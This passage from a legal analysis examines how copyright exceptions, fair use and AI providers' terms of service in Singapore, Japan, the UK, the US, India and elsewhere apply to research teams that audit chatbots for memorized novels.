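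An auditor shouldn't rely on the fact that a language model isn't a database in the ordinary sense. If breaching a database's terms makes access unlawful, a court could easily say the same of a chatbot. A more promising argument depends on what the broken term controls. The academy reads the lawful access condition as concerned only with terms on how someone gets to material, not terms on what they may do with it afterwards.

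| Term the auditor breaks | Probable effect on lawful access |
|---|---|
| Use only the official programming interface | Access is probably unlawful, because the term controls how users reach the service |
| Do not overload the service | Access is probably unlawful if the team's traffic causes an outage |
| Do not publish or analyse answers | Access is probably still lawful, because the term concerns later use |
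| Do not try to recover training data | Uncertain, because the forbidden prompt is also how the team reaches the text |

The ban on recovering training data matters most. A provider would call it an access term, because the team could not have reached the novel's text without breaking it. The team would reply that it had permission to use the chatbot and broke only a rule about what to ask. A provider could try to prevent this dispute by making all access conditional on obeying every rule, but the academy doubts that such wording necessarily turns a rule about use into a rule about access.

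There is also doubt whether the second illustration is good law. In Singapore, a breach of contract is a private wrong and isn't normally unlawful in itself. The courts treat statutory illustrations as examples that cannot widen the provision they illustrate. The academy concludes that the illustration doesn't make access in breach of contract unlawful, and recommends amending section 244 to make it unlawful. Neither the illustration nor the proposed amendment applies to terms that are void under section 187, Singapore's rule on contract override.

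The amendment would leave auditors worse off. At present, a team that breaks an access term can argue that it owes the provider damages at most. Under the amended section, it would also lose its copyright exception for the saved answers. A novelist could then sue the team for infringement, even if the provider didn't object to the breach.

The academy reads section 244 as requiring lawful access when someone makes the copy, so the team can keep analysing the answers it has already saved even if the provider closes the account a week later.

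A rightholder can't use a robots.txt file to withdraw a work from computational data analysis, because such files have no legal force in Singapore. The academy considered whether to change this and noted that it would be inconsistent to enforce a website owner's prohibition in a text file when a contract term forbidding the same analysis is void.

### Copies from an infringing source

Section 244 also requires, in general, that a team copying from an infringing source not know that the source is infringing. If the source is a flagrantly infringing website, the team must also have had no reasonable way of knowing. A team in Singapore therefore couldn't safely download Books3 instead of scanning books, because the collection's origin is widely known.

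The rule is less restrictive for the auditor when applied to the chatbot. Even if a model contains an infringing copy of a novel, the team can save the model's answers as long as it doesn't know the copy is infringing. It usually won't know, because a match between an answer and the novel doesn't show whether the provider had a licence or was covered by an exception.

The protection may end as evidence builds up. Once a court rules that a particular model contains infringing copies, a second team auditing it will struggle to plead ignorance about those works. Checking whether the provider has removed the novels may then be harder than discovering them was.

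Section 244 permits the use of infringing copies where necessary for a "prescribed purpose", meaning one that the government has set out in regulations. The government could remove the difficulty without a new Act by prescribing the testing of training-data claims.

### Sharing copies and publishing results

A team in Singapore can give reviewers both the scans and the saved answers to verify the match rates. The academy reads section 244 as also covering versions the team has prepared for analysis. Reviewers benefit from seeing these versions because an error in converting a scan to text can cause a genuine match to be missed. The section also permits communication to the public, but only for verification or collaborative research. A repository that admits researchers checking the results would be easier to defend than an open download link.

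In Japan, the recipient's purpose matters more than the recipient's role. Article 47-7 lets people pass copies made under Article 30-4 to the public, unless the purpose is enjoyment. A Japanese team could therefore give its files to another group for a different analysis without a joint project. Putting readable novels in an open folder would still be a bad idea, because people could download them to read and the novelists would have a strong case that the sharing unreasonably prejudiced their interests.

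| Issue | Japan | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the exception | Anyone | Anyone |
| Commercial audits | Allowed | Allowed |
| Opt-out by the rightholder | None | None |
| Source of the copy | No lawful access condition | Lawful access, and generally no source known to be infringing |
| Sending prompts | Allowed if the purpose isn't enjoyment | Doubtful, because the provider receives part of the work |
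| Sharing files | Allowed if the purpose isn't enjoyment | Only for verification or collaborative research |
| Printing short excerpts | Possible under Article 47-5 | Probably needs another exception, such as fair use |

Japan's rules are more accommodating than Singapore's for an audit of a commercial chatbot. Singapore's conditions are clearer in some respects, but they are written for a researcher who obtains a text, analyses it and keeps it private, not for one who sends part of the text to a chatbot and asks for the rest.

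### A team in Tokyo or Singapore and a model in the United States

Copyright is territorial. Each country's law governs copying within that country, so the Japanese and Singaporean exceptions can each protect the team only for acts in the country concerned. The academy explains that a person infringes Singapore copyright only by doing, or authorising, a restricted act in Singapore, and concludes that the permitted uses in section 244 are likewise limited to acts in Singapore.

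Suppose the university team works in Singapore and the provider runs its chatbot on servers in the United States. The team scans the novels and saves the chatbot's answers in Singapore, so section 244 governs both sets of copies. This is true even if the novelists are American, because Singapore protects works from countries in the main copyright treaties and applies its exceptions to them too.

The American servers also hold copies of the prompts and answers. An American novelist who objects to the team's part in making them could sue in the United States. The academy considers it unlikely that a defendant could rely on section 244 in a foreign court, and a team in Tokyo should expect the same difficulty with Article 30-4.

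The novelist would face obstacles too. The dispute would need a sufficient connection with the United States, and the court might decide that another country was a more suitable place to hear it. The novelist would also have to prove where the copying happened, which perhaps only the provider knows. Getty Images dropped its claim about the training of Stable Diffusion during the English trial, acknowledging that it was hard to prove the alleged copying had taken place in the United Kingdom.

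To rely on the Japanese exception, researchers elsewhere would need a colleague in Japan to do the scanning, prompting and comparison there and send back only the match rates. If a university in Berlin scans the novels, German law governs the scans, even if the project includes a colleague in Tokyo. If reviewers in Berlin asked for the underlying files, their copies would also need a basis in German law.

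The team could keep the entire test in Japan by using an open-weight model, but testing a proprietary chatbot will involve some copying wherever the provider has its servers.

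## The United Kingdom, the United States and other countries

A university team in London can use a text and data mining exception that copyright holders can't opt out of, but only for non-commercial research, and it may not pass its copies to anyone else. A team in New York has no mining exception and must rely on fair use, which is flexible enough that it could cover the whole audit, but the team can't be sure in advance that it will.

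### Section 29A in the UK

The UK's exception dates from 2014 and is in section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. A person with lawful access to a work may copy it so that someone with lawful access can carry out "a computational analysis of anything recorded in the work". The sole purpose must be non-commercial research, and the copy must carry an acknowledgement, normally the title and author, unless that is impossible. Bristows' *The text and data mining copyright exception in the UK* (2023) calls the exception "very narrowly circumscribed".

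The scans of the 100 novels meet these conditions. The team owns the books, uses software to analyse their wording, and can put the author and title at the top of each file. The section doesn't require a large number of works, so it also covers an audit of one novel. It doesn't cover the journalist who compares ten paperbacks by eye with a chatbot's answers, because that analysis isn't computational.

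Section 29A depends on the purpose of the research, not on who carries it out. An academic without an institution can therefore use it, and so can a campaigning organisation that Article 3 of the CDSM Directive would exclude. A newspaper or an auditing company usually can't, because its work is commercial. The University of Sheffield's *Text and Data Mining (TDM)*, a guide for researchers, rules out any "directly or indirectly profit-making purpose". A university team could also fail this test, for example if a publisher paid for the audit to strengthen its position in licensing talks.

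The saved answers raise the same doubt about lawful access as they do in the EU. Section 29A requires access "to the work". That wording favours the team, but only for books it owns.

### The UK's ban on transferring copies

A team that makes a copy under section 29A infringes copyright if it transfers the copy to anyone else without the copyright owner's permission. Unlike the German and Singaporean rules, the section has no exception for sharing copies with reviewers who want to check the results. The University of Sheffield tells its researchers never to share such copies, but says they can normally publish their code and findings such as frequency data, so a team should be able to publish its match rates.

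Reviewers could work on the team's own computers, or buy the novels and make their own scans under section 29A. At £10 each, the 100 novels would cost £1,000. Reviewers can't reproduce the chatbot's answers so easily, because the provider may have withdrawn the model by then.

As in Singapore, the ban may also affect the prompts. The team could argue that it never transfers the scan itself, and that 37 words are not a "substantial part" of the novel, the minimum that UK copyright protects. But courts judge substantiality by quality as well as length, and British judges have followed the *Infopaq* ruling that an 11-word extract can be protected.

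The team could rely on section 29A for the scans, but fair dealing for non-commercial research is a safer basis for the prompts. The Intellectual Property Office's *Exceptions to copyright* (2014) lists this exception separately from text and data mining. Fair dealing does not ban transfer, and it suits short extracts better than scans of whole books.

Section 29A also forbids using the copies for any other purpose. The team should therefore choose an account whose prompts the provider doesn't use for training. This is also good scientific practice, because a later audit might otherwise find passages that the model learned from the first one.

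### The UK government's 2026 report

When the UK government consulted on copyright and AI from December 2024 to February 2025, it preferred a much broader exception that would permit mining for any purpose but let rightholders opt out. The consultation received 11,520 responses, as Wilkins (2026) notes in *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*.

The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 18 March 2026, considered four options. Fairhurst (2026) writes in *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published* that the government has "essentially binned all of its options" and will wait for developments in litigation, the economy and other countries' rules. The litigation includes *Getty Images v Stability AI*, which Getty has taken to the Court of Appeal, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't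 address all UK AI copyright questions*.

On 13 October 2026 Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons committee for culture and media, told the minister Ian Murray in a letter that the opt-out was no longer the preferred option and that the government had not yet said what regulatory action it would take. Dinenage also asked which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright.

Authors have reason to welcome the government's retreat from its earlier proposal, but the retreat leaves commercial auditors without a mining exception. The proposal would have allowed a newspaper to scan any novel whose rightholder hadn't opted out.

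The UK also hasn't adopted a duty to disclose training data that would make audits less necessary. Edward Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights* asks for disclosure detailed enough for creators to identify their own works. In its reply of 27 August 2026, the government promised only to look at best practice on transparency as part of a wider review.

### Fair use and copying in order to analyse

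The United States has no statute on text and data mining. Section 107 of its Copyright Act permits fair use, gives research and news reporting as examples, and tells courts to consider four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the person used, and how important that part was;
4. the effect on the market for the work or its value.

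Anyone who relies on fair use has to justify it. Courts can judge different uses of the same work differently, so a research team that is allowed to scan a novel might not be allowed to publish excerpts from it.

Under the first factor, courts ask whether a use is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. In several cases, courts have approved copying to learn something about a work or to reach material that copyright doesn't protect.

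In *Sega v Accolade* (1992), the games company Accolade copied the code from Sega's cartridges to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. An appeals court held that this was fair use because copying was the only way to reach the functional parts of the code. An auditor also copies protected text to obtain unprotected information, but the analogy has limits. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) explains that the trial judge in *Thomson Reuters v Ross* distinguished such cases because they concerned functional computer code and because the copying had been necessary to innovate.

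The later cases about text are closer to an audit. In *Authors Guild v Google* (2015), the court approved Google's scanning of more than 20 million books to build a search engine. In *Authors Guild v HathiTrust* (2014), university libraries used scans for a search that showed only which pages a term appeared on and how many times it appeared. The match rates in an audit show readers even less of a novel's text.

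*A.V. v iParadigms* (2009) is perhaps the best precedent for an auditor. It concerned Turnitin, a commercial service that stored students' essays and compared later essays with them to detect plagiarism. The court held that this was fair use, even though the company kept complete copies and made a profit. The audit team also stores complete works to find matching text. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, points out that the trial judge in *ROSS* didn't discuss *iParadigms*, *HathiTrust* or *Authors Guild v Google*.

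### The other three factors

The second factor favours the novelists because copyright protects fiction more strongly than factual writing. Courts rarely treat this factor as decisive, and Google won even though its scans included novels.

The third factor depends on how the team designs the test. Copying a whole book can be fair if the purpose requires it, as full-text search does. The team needs the whole novel if it moves a window through the text to measure coverage, or if it wants to recognise a passage from anywhere in the book. If it tests only 200 fixed passages, it uses about 14,800 of the novel's 80,000 words, less than a fifth, and would need a good reason to scan the rest.

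Courts also consider how much text reaches the public. Google's book search displayed snippets of about an eighth of a page and permanently blocked some parts of each book. Even after a long effort, the plaintiffs could assemble no more than 16% of a book, in scattered pieces. Three excerpts of 37 words total 111 words, far less than that.

The fourth factor, the effect on the market for the work, should favour the team because a table of match rates is no substitute for a novel. The novelists' better argument is that unlicensed copying could deprive them of licence fees. In *American Geophysical Union v Texaco* (1994), an oil company's researcher photocopied journal articles for future use, and an appeals court rejected fair use partly because the company could have bought a licence. Copying for research is therefore not automatically fair use. If publishers began to sell affordable licences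 for auditing AI models, a team that copied without one would have a weaker case.

### Two rulings on training from June 2025

In *Bartz v Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco held that training language models on books was fair use. He also approved Anthropic's scanning of printed books it had bought, which helps an auditor who scans paperbacks. But Anthropic destroyed each printed book after scanning it, so the digital copy replaced the paper one, and there was no evidence that it had shared the scans outside the company. The audit team keeps its paperbacks, so it has two copies of each novel. It can rely on the research purpose of the second copy, but not simply on a change of format.

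Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v Meta*. He stressed that the authors had presented too little evidence of harm to their market, and warned that training on protected books without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances. His main concern was that a model could flood the market with competing books. An audit doesn't create this risk because it produces measurements rather than books.

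Extraction tests were also useful evidence in *Kadrey*. Experts tried to make Meta's Llama models reproduce the plaintiffs' books and recovered no more than about 50 words from any book. This supported Meta's case and is consistent with what Cooper and colleagues found for *Sandman Slim*. A test of *Harry Potter*, whose author was not a plaintiff, would have produced very different evidence.

Both rulings come from trial courts and don't bind judges elsewhere. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues in a brief against OpenAI that AI companies are wrong to rely on either ruling. It filed the brief in a group of New York cases in which OpenAI has asked the judge to rule in its favour without a trial.

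### Thomson Reuters v Ross

The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit decided *Thomson Reuters v Ross* on 29 September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The decision binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands.

Ross Intelligence was a start-up that wanted to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. According to Judge Montgomery-Reeves's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), Ross trained its search engine on about 25,000 memos written by a contractor, each of which matched a legal question with passages from court decisions. The contractor based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law, and the case concerned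 2,243 headnotes. Ross's system didn't generate text of its own and showed users only passages from the decisions, which are free of copyright.

Ross argued that training gave the headnotes a new purpose. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the court instead considered the finished product's purpose. Both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, so Ross's use was "minimally transformative, at best". The court distinguished *Authors Guild v Google* because Google's search served a different purpose from reading a book and could lead people to buy one.

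This view of purpose helps an auditor, because an audit produces a set of match rates, which doesn't substitute for a novel. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) notes that Ross hadn't used the headnotes merely for internal research. The audit is research, and the team isn't building a rival chatbot.

The court also distinguished cases like *Sega*, because copying had been necessary there, and wrote that "[u]nlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." Ross could have written its questions from about ten million court decisions without touching the headnotes, but the headnotes made the work easier.

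This distinction favors a well-designed audit, because testing a model on another book can't show whether it has memorized *Sandman Slim*. A team that wanted only to show that a model can memorize novels could lawfully use *Frankenstein* instead, but that book can't be used to check a provider's claim that it didn't train on books still in copyright. The distinction also counts against a team that scans whole novels only because picking out the necessary pages would take longer.

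Copying word for word doesn't rule out fair use in the Third Circuit. In April 2026 the court held in *ASTM v UpCodes* that a website probably made fair use of technical standards by republishing them as part of building codes. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* explains that the website had a distinct purpose, to tell people what the law is, and that the standards body hadn't proved it was losing its market.

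A footnote in *Ross* is more worrying for auditors. According to Brinsa, people working for Ross tried to get into Westlaw with an investor's login after learning that this broke Westlaw's terms, and one used a student account while hiding where he worked. The court said this conduct counted against the company, as far as good faith still matters to fair use. An auditor who opens a chatbot account under a false identity could therefore weaken a copyright defence as well as break a contract. Openly breaching a ban on extraction is easier to defend, especially if the team tells the provider what it found.

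### How the precedents apply to each act

The argument for fair use is strongest for the scans and the saved answers, because courts have approved similar copying before. There is no close precedent for the prompts, though each contains very little text.

| Act | Closest precedent | Where the comparison is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Making reference texts | *Bartz*, on scanning purchased books | Anthropic destroyed the printed copies |
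| Querying | None | The provider receives the text and may want to stop the research |
| Storing the output | *iParadigms*, on keeping essays for comparison | Students handed in the essays, whereas the auditor tries to make the model produce the novel |
| Sharing with reviewers | *Authors Guild v Google*, on giving scans to libraries | Those libraries had supplied the books, but reviewers may not own the novels |
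| Publishing excerpts | *Authors Guild v Google*, on snippets | Google chose snippets by search term, while the auditor selects passages that the model reproduced |

If the team and the provider's servers are both in the United States, fair use governs the copying at both ends.

### Where a US audit could still fail

Using pirated books is the most avoidable risk. In *Bartz*, Alsup refused to excuse Anthropic for building a permanent library from more than seven million pirated copies, though he approved the training. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the settlement was approved in July 2026. Chhabria was more lenient in *Kadrey*, holding that a court should consider the downloads in light of their eventual purpose. The Copyright Alliance wants the knowing use of pirated sources to weigh heavily against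 fair use.

An auditor could rely on Chhabria's reasoning to download Books3 for research, but would take a large risk to save a modest sum. At $15 each, the 200 books that Cooper and colleagues tested would cost about $3,000. File-sharing software can also upload pieces of a file to other users while it downloads, and distributing books this way seems unlikely to help an audit.

Bulk copying is harder to assess, because a larger sample usually makes the results more reliable. Google won its case after scanning millions of books, so the number alone can't be decisive. But the court took Google's security measures seriously, since a leak could have made whole books free online. A team that scans 10,000 novels therefore needs better security than one that scans 100, and should be able to explain why 100 wouldn't be enough.

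Publishing long passages would weaken the team's position under the third and fourth fair use factors. Even a short extract can be too much in unusual circumstances. In *Harper & Row v Nation* (1985), a magazine printed about 300 words from former president Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs. The Supreme Court rejected its fair use defense because the magazine had taken the heart of the book and damaged a sale of exclusive rights. Auditors should be especially careful with unpublished drafts.

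How much an auditor could owe if an audit infringes copyright depends on who the auditor is. If the rightholder registered the copyright in time, a US court can award statutory damages, which don't require proof of loss. These normally start at $750 per work and can reach $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. For 100 novels, the range is $75,000 to $15 million.

A court must cancel statutory damages if employees of a non-profit educational institution copied works as part of their jobs and reasonably believed that the copying was fair use. This is an important protection for university researchers, but journalists and commercial auditors don't get it. It covers only reproduction, so it wouldn't necessarily help a university that posts long passages online. Writing down its fair use reasoning before it starts would help a university team, because the protection depends on having had reasonable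 grounds.

### ANI v OpenAI in India

Indian law permits fair dealing, which, unlike US fair use, covers only the purposes listed in the statute. One of them is private or personal use, including research. On 24 July 2026 the Delhi High Court considered how this applies to AI in a case the news agency ANI brought against OpenAI.

Justice Amit Bansal refused ANI's request for an order restraining OpenAI while the case continues. Prasad (2026), in *'OpenAI's Act Of Storing ANI's Works Does Not Amount To Copyright Infringement'*, reports that the judge didn't consider storing ANI's works to be infringement. The judge treated their use for training as fair dealing, according to Kishor (2026) in *OpenAI can use copyrighted content to train ChatGPT*. These findings are preliminary, as Mishra notes in *Delhi HC Refuses To Restrain OpenAI*, so the court could reach a different conclusion after a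 full trial.

The court also ruled on whether ChatGPT's answers infringe copyright, which *Delhi HC's OpenAI-ANI ruling* (Hindustan Times, 2026) lists as one of three main issues. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) treats the outcome as a narrow escape for OpenAI that depended on the difference between retrieving an article and memorizing it. A rightholder who wants to prove memorization therefore needs tests with web search switched off.

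ANI has challenged the order. Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026) reports ANI's argument that Indian law provides for fair dealing, not fair use. If ANI wins on this point, AI companies will have to fit commercial training into one of the listed purposes.

That result is less of a threat to an auditor, because an audit is research in the ordinary sense. But the statute refers to private or personal use, which could describe an academic working alone more easily than a university team that shares its files and publishes its results.

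### Rules in Switzerland, Canada, South Korea and Israel

Since 2020, Article 24d of the Swiss Copyright Act has permitted copying for scientific research if a technical process requires the copy and the researcher has lawful access to the work. This exception suits the scans and saved answers well, and the team may keep the copies afterwards as an archive or backup. The article doesn't exclude commercial research, so an auditing company with a sound scientific method could use it. It permits only copying, so the team would need another legal basis to publish excerpts.

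Canada has no mining exception, but its fair dealing rule covers research. In *CCH v Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004), the Supreme Court interpreted research broadly enough to include lawyers' work for paying clients. A newspaper or an auditing company could therefore argue that its audit is research. It would still have to show that the copying was fair. The court listed six considerations for judging fairness, including the amount copied and whether there was an alternative.

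South Korea and Israel have fair use clauses with factors similar to those in US law. South Korea's clause, Article 35-5 of its Copyright Act, also includes the second and third conditions of the three-step test. Israel's Ministry of Justice published an opinion in December 2022 that fair use generally covers copying works for machine learning. The opinion didn't extend to model outputs, which limits its value for an audit based on them.

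For these four countries, the table gives the law as of 2025.

| Country | Main rule | Commercial audit | Main difficulty for an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Section 29A, for computational analysis | No | The team can't give copies to reviewers |
| United States | Fair use | Possible | The result depends on four factors |
| India | Fair dealing for private or personal use, including research | Doubtful | Institutional research may not count as private or personal |
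| Switzerland | Article 24d, for scientific research | Possible | The exception covers only copying |
| Canada | Fair dealing for research | Possible | The team must show that the copying was fair |
| South Korea | Fair use, Article 35-5 | Possible | The use must not conflict with normal exploitation |
| Israel | Fair use, section 19 | Possible | The official opinion concerns training, not outputs |

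## Terms of service and when the law overrides them

The university team makes a contract with the provider when it opens its account, whichever copyright exception it relies on. Providers usually have separate terms for people who chat on a website and for customers who connect their own software through the programming interface (API). The API terms cover most of the team's work.

### What four providers forbid

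OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which cover individuals using ChatGPT, prohibit "automatically or programmatically extracting data or Output". A researcher who ran a script on the ChatGPT website to collect answers would break that rule. The general version of the terms took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms. The terms for API customers are less strict. A June 2025 copy of OpenAI's services agreement forbids extracting data "other than as permitted through the Services", and an API is designed to return text to software. OpenAI could still argue that it permits customers to collect answers but not to recover the training data behind them.

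Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers to reverse engineer or duplicate the service, but have no specific rule on extraction. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* shows that the version dated June 17, 2025 was still in force on October 21, 2026. Customers must also follow Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which bans bypassing guardrails without prior authorisation. The current policy took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. For individual users, Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) ban scraping, as well as automated access without an API key.

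Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) come closest to naming a memorization audit. Users may not try to "extract or replicate any component of the Services, including the underlying data or models". "Underlying data" is a natural description of training data, and a court would probably read it that way. An auditor could still argue that the clause is about stealing the model, because its only example is a model's weights.

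The fourth provider is the French company Mistral AI. Its *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026), which cover customers who reach its models through a cloud company or reseller, prohibit "model extraction or stealing attacks". In computer security, model extraction means copying a model's abilities or weights by querying it, not recovering training text. Two other clauses are a bigger problem for auditors. One bans vulnerability testing "or similar testing", and the other bans intentionally generating output that infringes someone's rights. Mistral AI's *Terms of Service for consumers in the European Economic Area* (2026), effective April 7, contain similar bans.

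| Contract | Extracting output or data | Reverse engineering | Bypassing safeguards | Competing models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals in Europe | No automated extraction | Banned, unless the law forbids the ban | Banned | Banned |
| Anthropic, commercial terms (June 2025) and usage policy (November 2026) | No specific rule | Banned | Banned without authorisation | Banned |
| Google, Gemini API (March 2026) | No extraction of "underlying data" | Banned | Banned | Banned |
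| Mistral, partner-served models (May 2026) | Outputs only | Banned, unless the law forbids the ban | Banned | Not among the listed restrictions |

The bans on competing models shouldn't apply to the team, because it isn't training a model. It is harder to judge whether a ban on reverse engineering covers the team's work. The phrase normally means taking a product apart to learn how it works, but the team wants to learn what went into the product. Courts often interpret an unclear clause against the party that wrote it, but Anthropic's commercial terms rule out that argument by providing that neither side counts as the drafter.

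None of these contracts exempts research into training data. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) lets the company make exceptions on scientific grounds at its discretion, and *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* also mentions journalistic and academic uses. Those exceptions apply to the policy's ban on getting around safety filters, but they don't lift the separate API ban on extracting underlying data. OpenAI's usage policies in early 2025 had a broader exemption, which allowed research to circumvent safeguards if it followed the company's publication rules. An auditor has to check the version in force on the day of the test and keep a copy.

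Some restrictions apply only to certain settings or models. Google's API terms forbid customers to analyse answers grounded in its search engine, and let them store those answers only in limited cases. The team already has to switch search off to get good evidence, and these terms are another reason to do so. Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* forbid customers to disclose output from some pre-release products to third parties, though Google exempts a list of models. An auditor who tests a preview model that isn't on the list would need Google's written permission to show reviewers the answers.

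### What happens after a breach

The provider will probably close or restrict the account, because it can do so without going to court. Anthropic may suspend a customer it reasonably believes has broken its restrictions, and its usage policy also mentions warnings and slower service. Google sends a notice when it confirms a violation of its use policy, and takes further steps if the violations continue. OpenAI's European terms and Mistral's let users appeal, but a successful appeal may come too late if the provider has withdrawn the model by then.

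Suing for breach of contract is slower and probably less attractive to the provider. It would normally have to prove a loss, but the team has paid for the computing it used. Its real losses might come from bad publicity and a lawsuit by a novelist, but Anthropic's commercial terms exclude damages for lost goodwill and other indirect losses. They also cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Ahmed and colleagues spent about $120 on the requests that recovered most of *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the cap would be about $120 for a customer who used the account for nothing else that year.

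The liability cap doesn't prevent Anthropic from asking a court to stop the audit. It also doesn't cover the customer's duty to indemnify Anthropic, which means paying for its defence and any judgment if an outsider sues over the customer's prompts or a breach of the restrictions. A novelist who sued over the opening lines in the team's prompts could in theory trigger this duty, although it doesn't apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of the law. Mistral's partner-served terms are harsher because their liability cap doesn't apply to a breach of the restrictions.

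Providers offer business customers some protection in return, but an auditor will struggle to claim it. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, the company protects API customers against claims that an output infringes copyright. This protection doesn't apply if the customer knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe, or ignored the filters. A team that is comparing outputs with the text of a novel would find it hard to argue that it didn't know.

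### How contract override works

Contract override makes a clause in the terms unenforceable against a particular act if an exception covers that act, the legislature has protected that exception from contracts, and the clause restricts the act. The team has to check all three conditions. Even if they are met, the clause still applies to other acts, and the rest of the contract remains in force.

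| Rule | What it protects | Effect on a conflicting term |
|---|---|---|
| CDSM Directive, Article 7(1) | Article 3 mining by research organisations, but not Article 4 | Unenforceable |
| German Copyright Act, section 60g | Sections 60c and 60d, on research, but not section 44b | The rightholder can't rely on it |
| UK, section 29A(5) | Copies for computational analysis in non-commercial research | Unenforceable |
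| UK, section 29(4B) | Fair dealing for research | Unenforceable |
| Singapore, section 187 | Computational data analysis under section 244 | Void |
| Japan | No statutory rule for Article 30-4 | Depends on general contract law |

In the EU, this further separates what a university and a newspaper may legally do. Suppose a publisher sells both access to an online library of novels and bans mining in the contract. The university can ignore the ban if it meets the conditions of Article 3, but the newspaper is bound by the ban because it relies on Article 4.

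The UK's section 29A(5) protects only "the making of a copy". This covers a scan or a saved answer, but not the number of prompts a customer may send. Section 29(4B) protects any act that counts as fair dealing for research, so it is more useful for short extracts in prompts. Singapore's section 187 has the broadest wording of the three countries, voiding terms that restrict a permitted use "directly or indirectly".

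Japan's Copyright Act has no equivalent rule overriding contract terms that ban data analysis. A Japanese court would have to decide whether such a term is void under Article 90 of the Civil Code because it is contrary to public policy. In 2022 a study group for Japan's economy ministry thought there was a considerable possibility that courts would strike down terms forbidding the use of works for AI training and similar analysis. Other lawyers put more weight on freedom of contract. The study group's reasoning would help a team barred from analysing a novel, but it applies less directly to terms on how people use a chatbot.

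The lawful access condition can also undermine the contract override in Article 7(1). Szkalej argues in *The Paradox of Lawful Text and Data Mining?* that researchers must first ask for access, often by subscribing, which lets copyright holders set legal and technical terms that may defeat an exception meant to be mandatory. A provider could similarly argue that an audit team broke its terms, so the team's access was unlawful, Article 3 doesn't apply, and Article 7(1) has nothing to protect. The sensible answer is that a clause the law refuses to enforce can't decide whether access was lawful, because otherwise Article 7(1) would achieve very little.

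Whether an override applies also depends on which law governs the contract. Anthropic's commercial terms put customers in the EU, Switzerland and the UK under Irish law, which includes Ireland's version of Article 7(1), and send disputes to an arbitrator in Dublin. A London team would therefore have to persuade the arbitrator that a British rule such as section 29A(5) applies despite the choice of Irish law. OpenAI's European terms apply the law of the user's home country, except for commercial or business use. For that they choose Californian law, which has no comparable override.

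### A provider that owns none of the books

Legislators wrote these rules with publishers in mind, typically a journal publisher that owns the articles, sells a university a subscription and then forbids mining. A chatbot provider differs because it has no copyright in the team's 100 novels and its terms cover its own service.

On a broad reading, the override applies even if the party imposing the contract doesn't own the copyright. Article 7(1) covers "any contractual provision" that is contrary to the exception, and the British and Singaporean rules don't mention the owner either. Universities often get articles from database companies that license them from publishers, so if the override bound only owners, a publisher could evade it by having the database company impose the ban. Szkalej points out that the Court of Justice has moved away from reading exceptions as strictly as possible.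 In *FAPL v QC Leisure* (2011), a case about showing football matches in pubs, the Court held that the interpretation of an exception must preserve its effectiveness.

On a narrow reading, a copyright exception only removes the copyright owner's power to object. A provider that bans extraction isn't exercising copyright, so its ban doesn't conflict with the exception. It may have other reasons for the ban, such as protecting private data or keeping its service running. Section 60g of the German Copyright Act supports this reading because it prevents only "the rightholder" from relying on the conflicting term. A German team would have to argue that a court should interpret "the rightholder" more broadly to match the directive.

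The Court of Justice hasn't decided between the two readings. The broad one seems better for a clause that forbids a research organisation to save or analyse output, because that clause directly prevents copying that Article 3 allows. If the copyright owner can't forbid the copy, a company with no rights in the novel probably shouldn't be able to either. The narrow reading is more convincing for limits on traffic and bans on false identities or bypassing safeguards, because those clauses control how customers behave on the service and would apply equally to someone asking for recipes.

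Google's ban on extracting underlying data falls between the two. It resembles a restriction on copying because it restricts attempts to reach text, but it also protects the model. Even on the broad reading, the team would have to show that Article 3 covers extraction, which is also uncertain.

The "unless the law forbids the ban" wording in some of the reverse-engineering clauses probably has a different origin. ConductAtlas' *Use Restrictions* connects it with the EU's 2009 Software Directive. The directive lets a person entitled to use a copy of a program observe, study and test it to learn the ideas behind it, and a contract can't take this right away. This override does bind the company that made the product. But an API customer never receives a copy of the model, so someone who downloads an open-weight model has a stronger claim. Lawyers also disagree about whether weights are a computer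 program at all.

### Losing the clause but keeping the account

Even when Article 7(1) makes a clause unenforceable, it doesn't give anyone a right to an account or oblige the provider to keep answering queries. Anthropic's commercial terms let the company end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, so it doesn't need to prove a breach.

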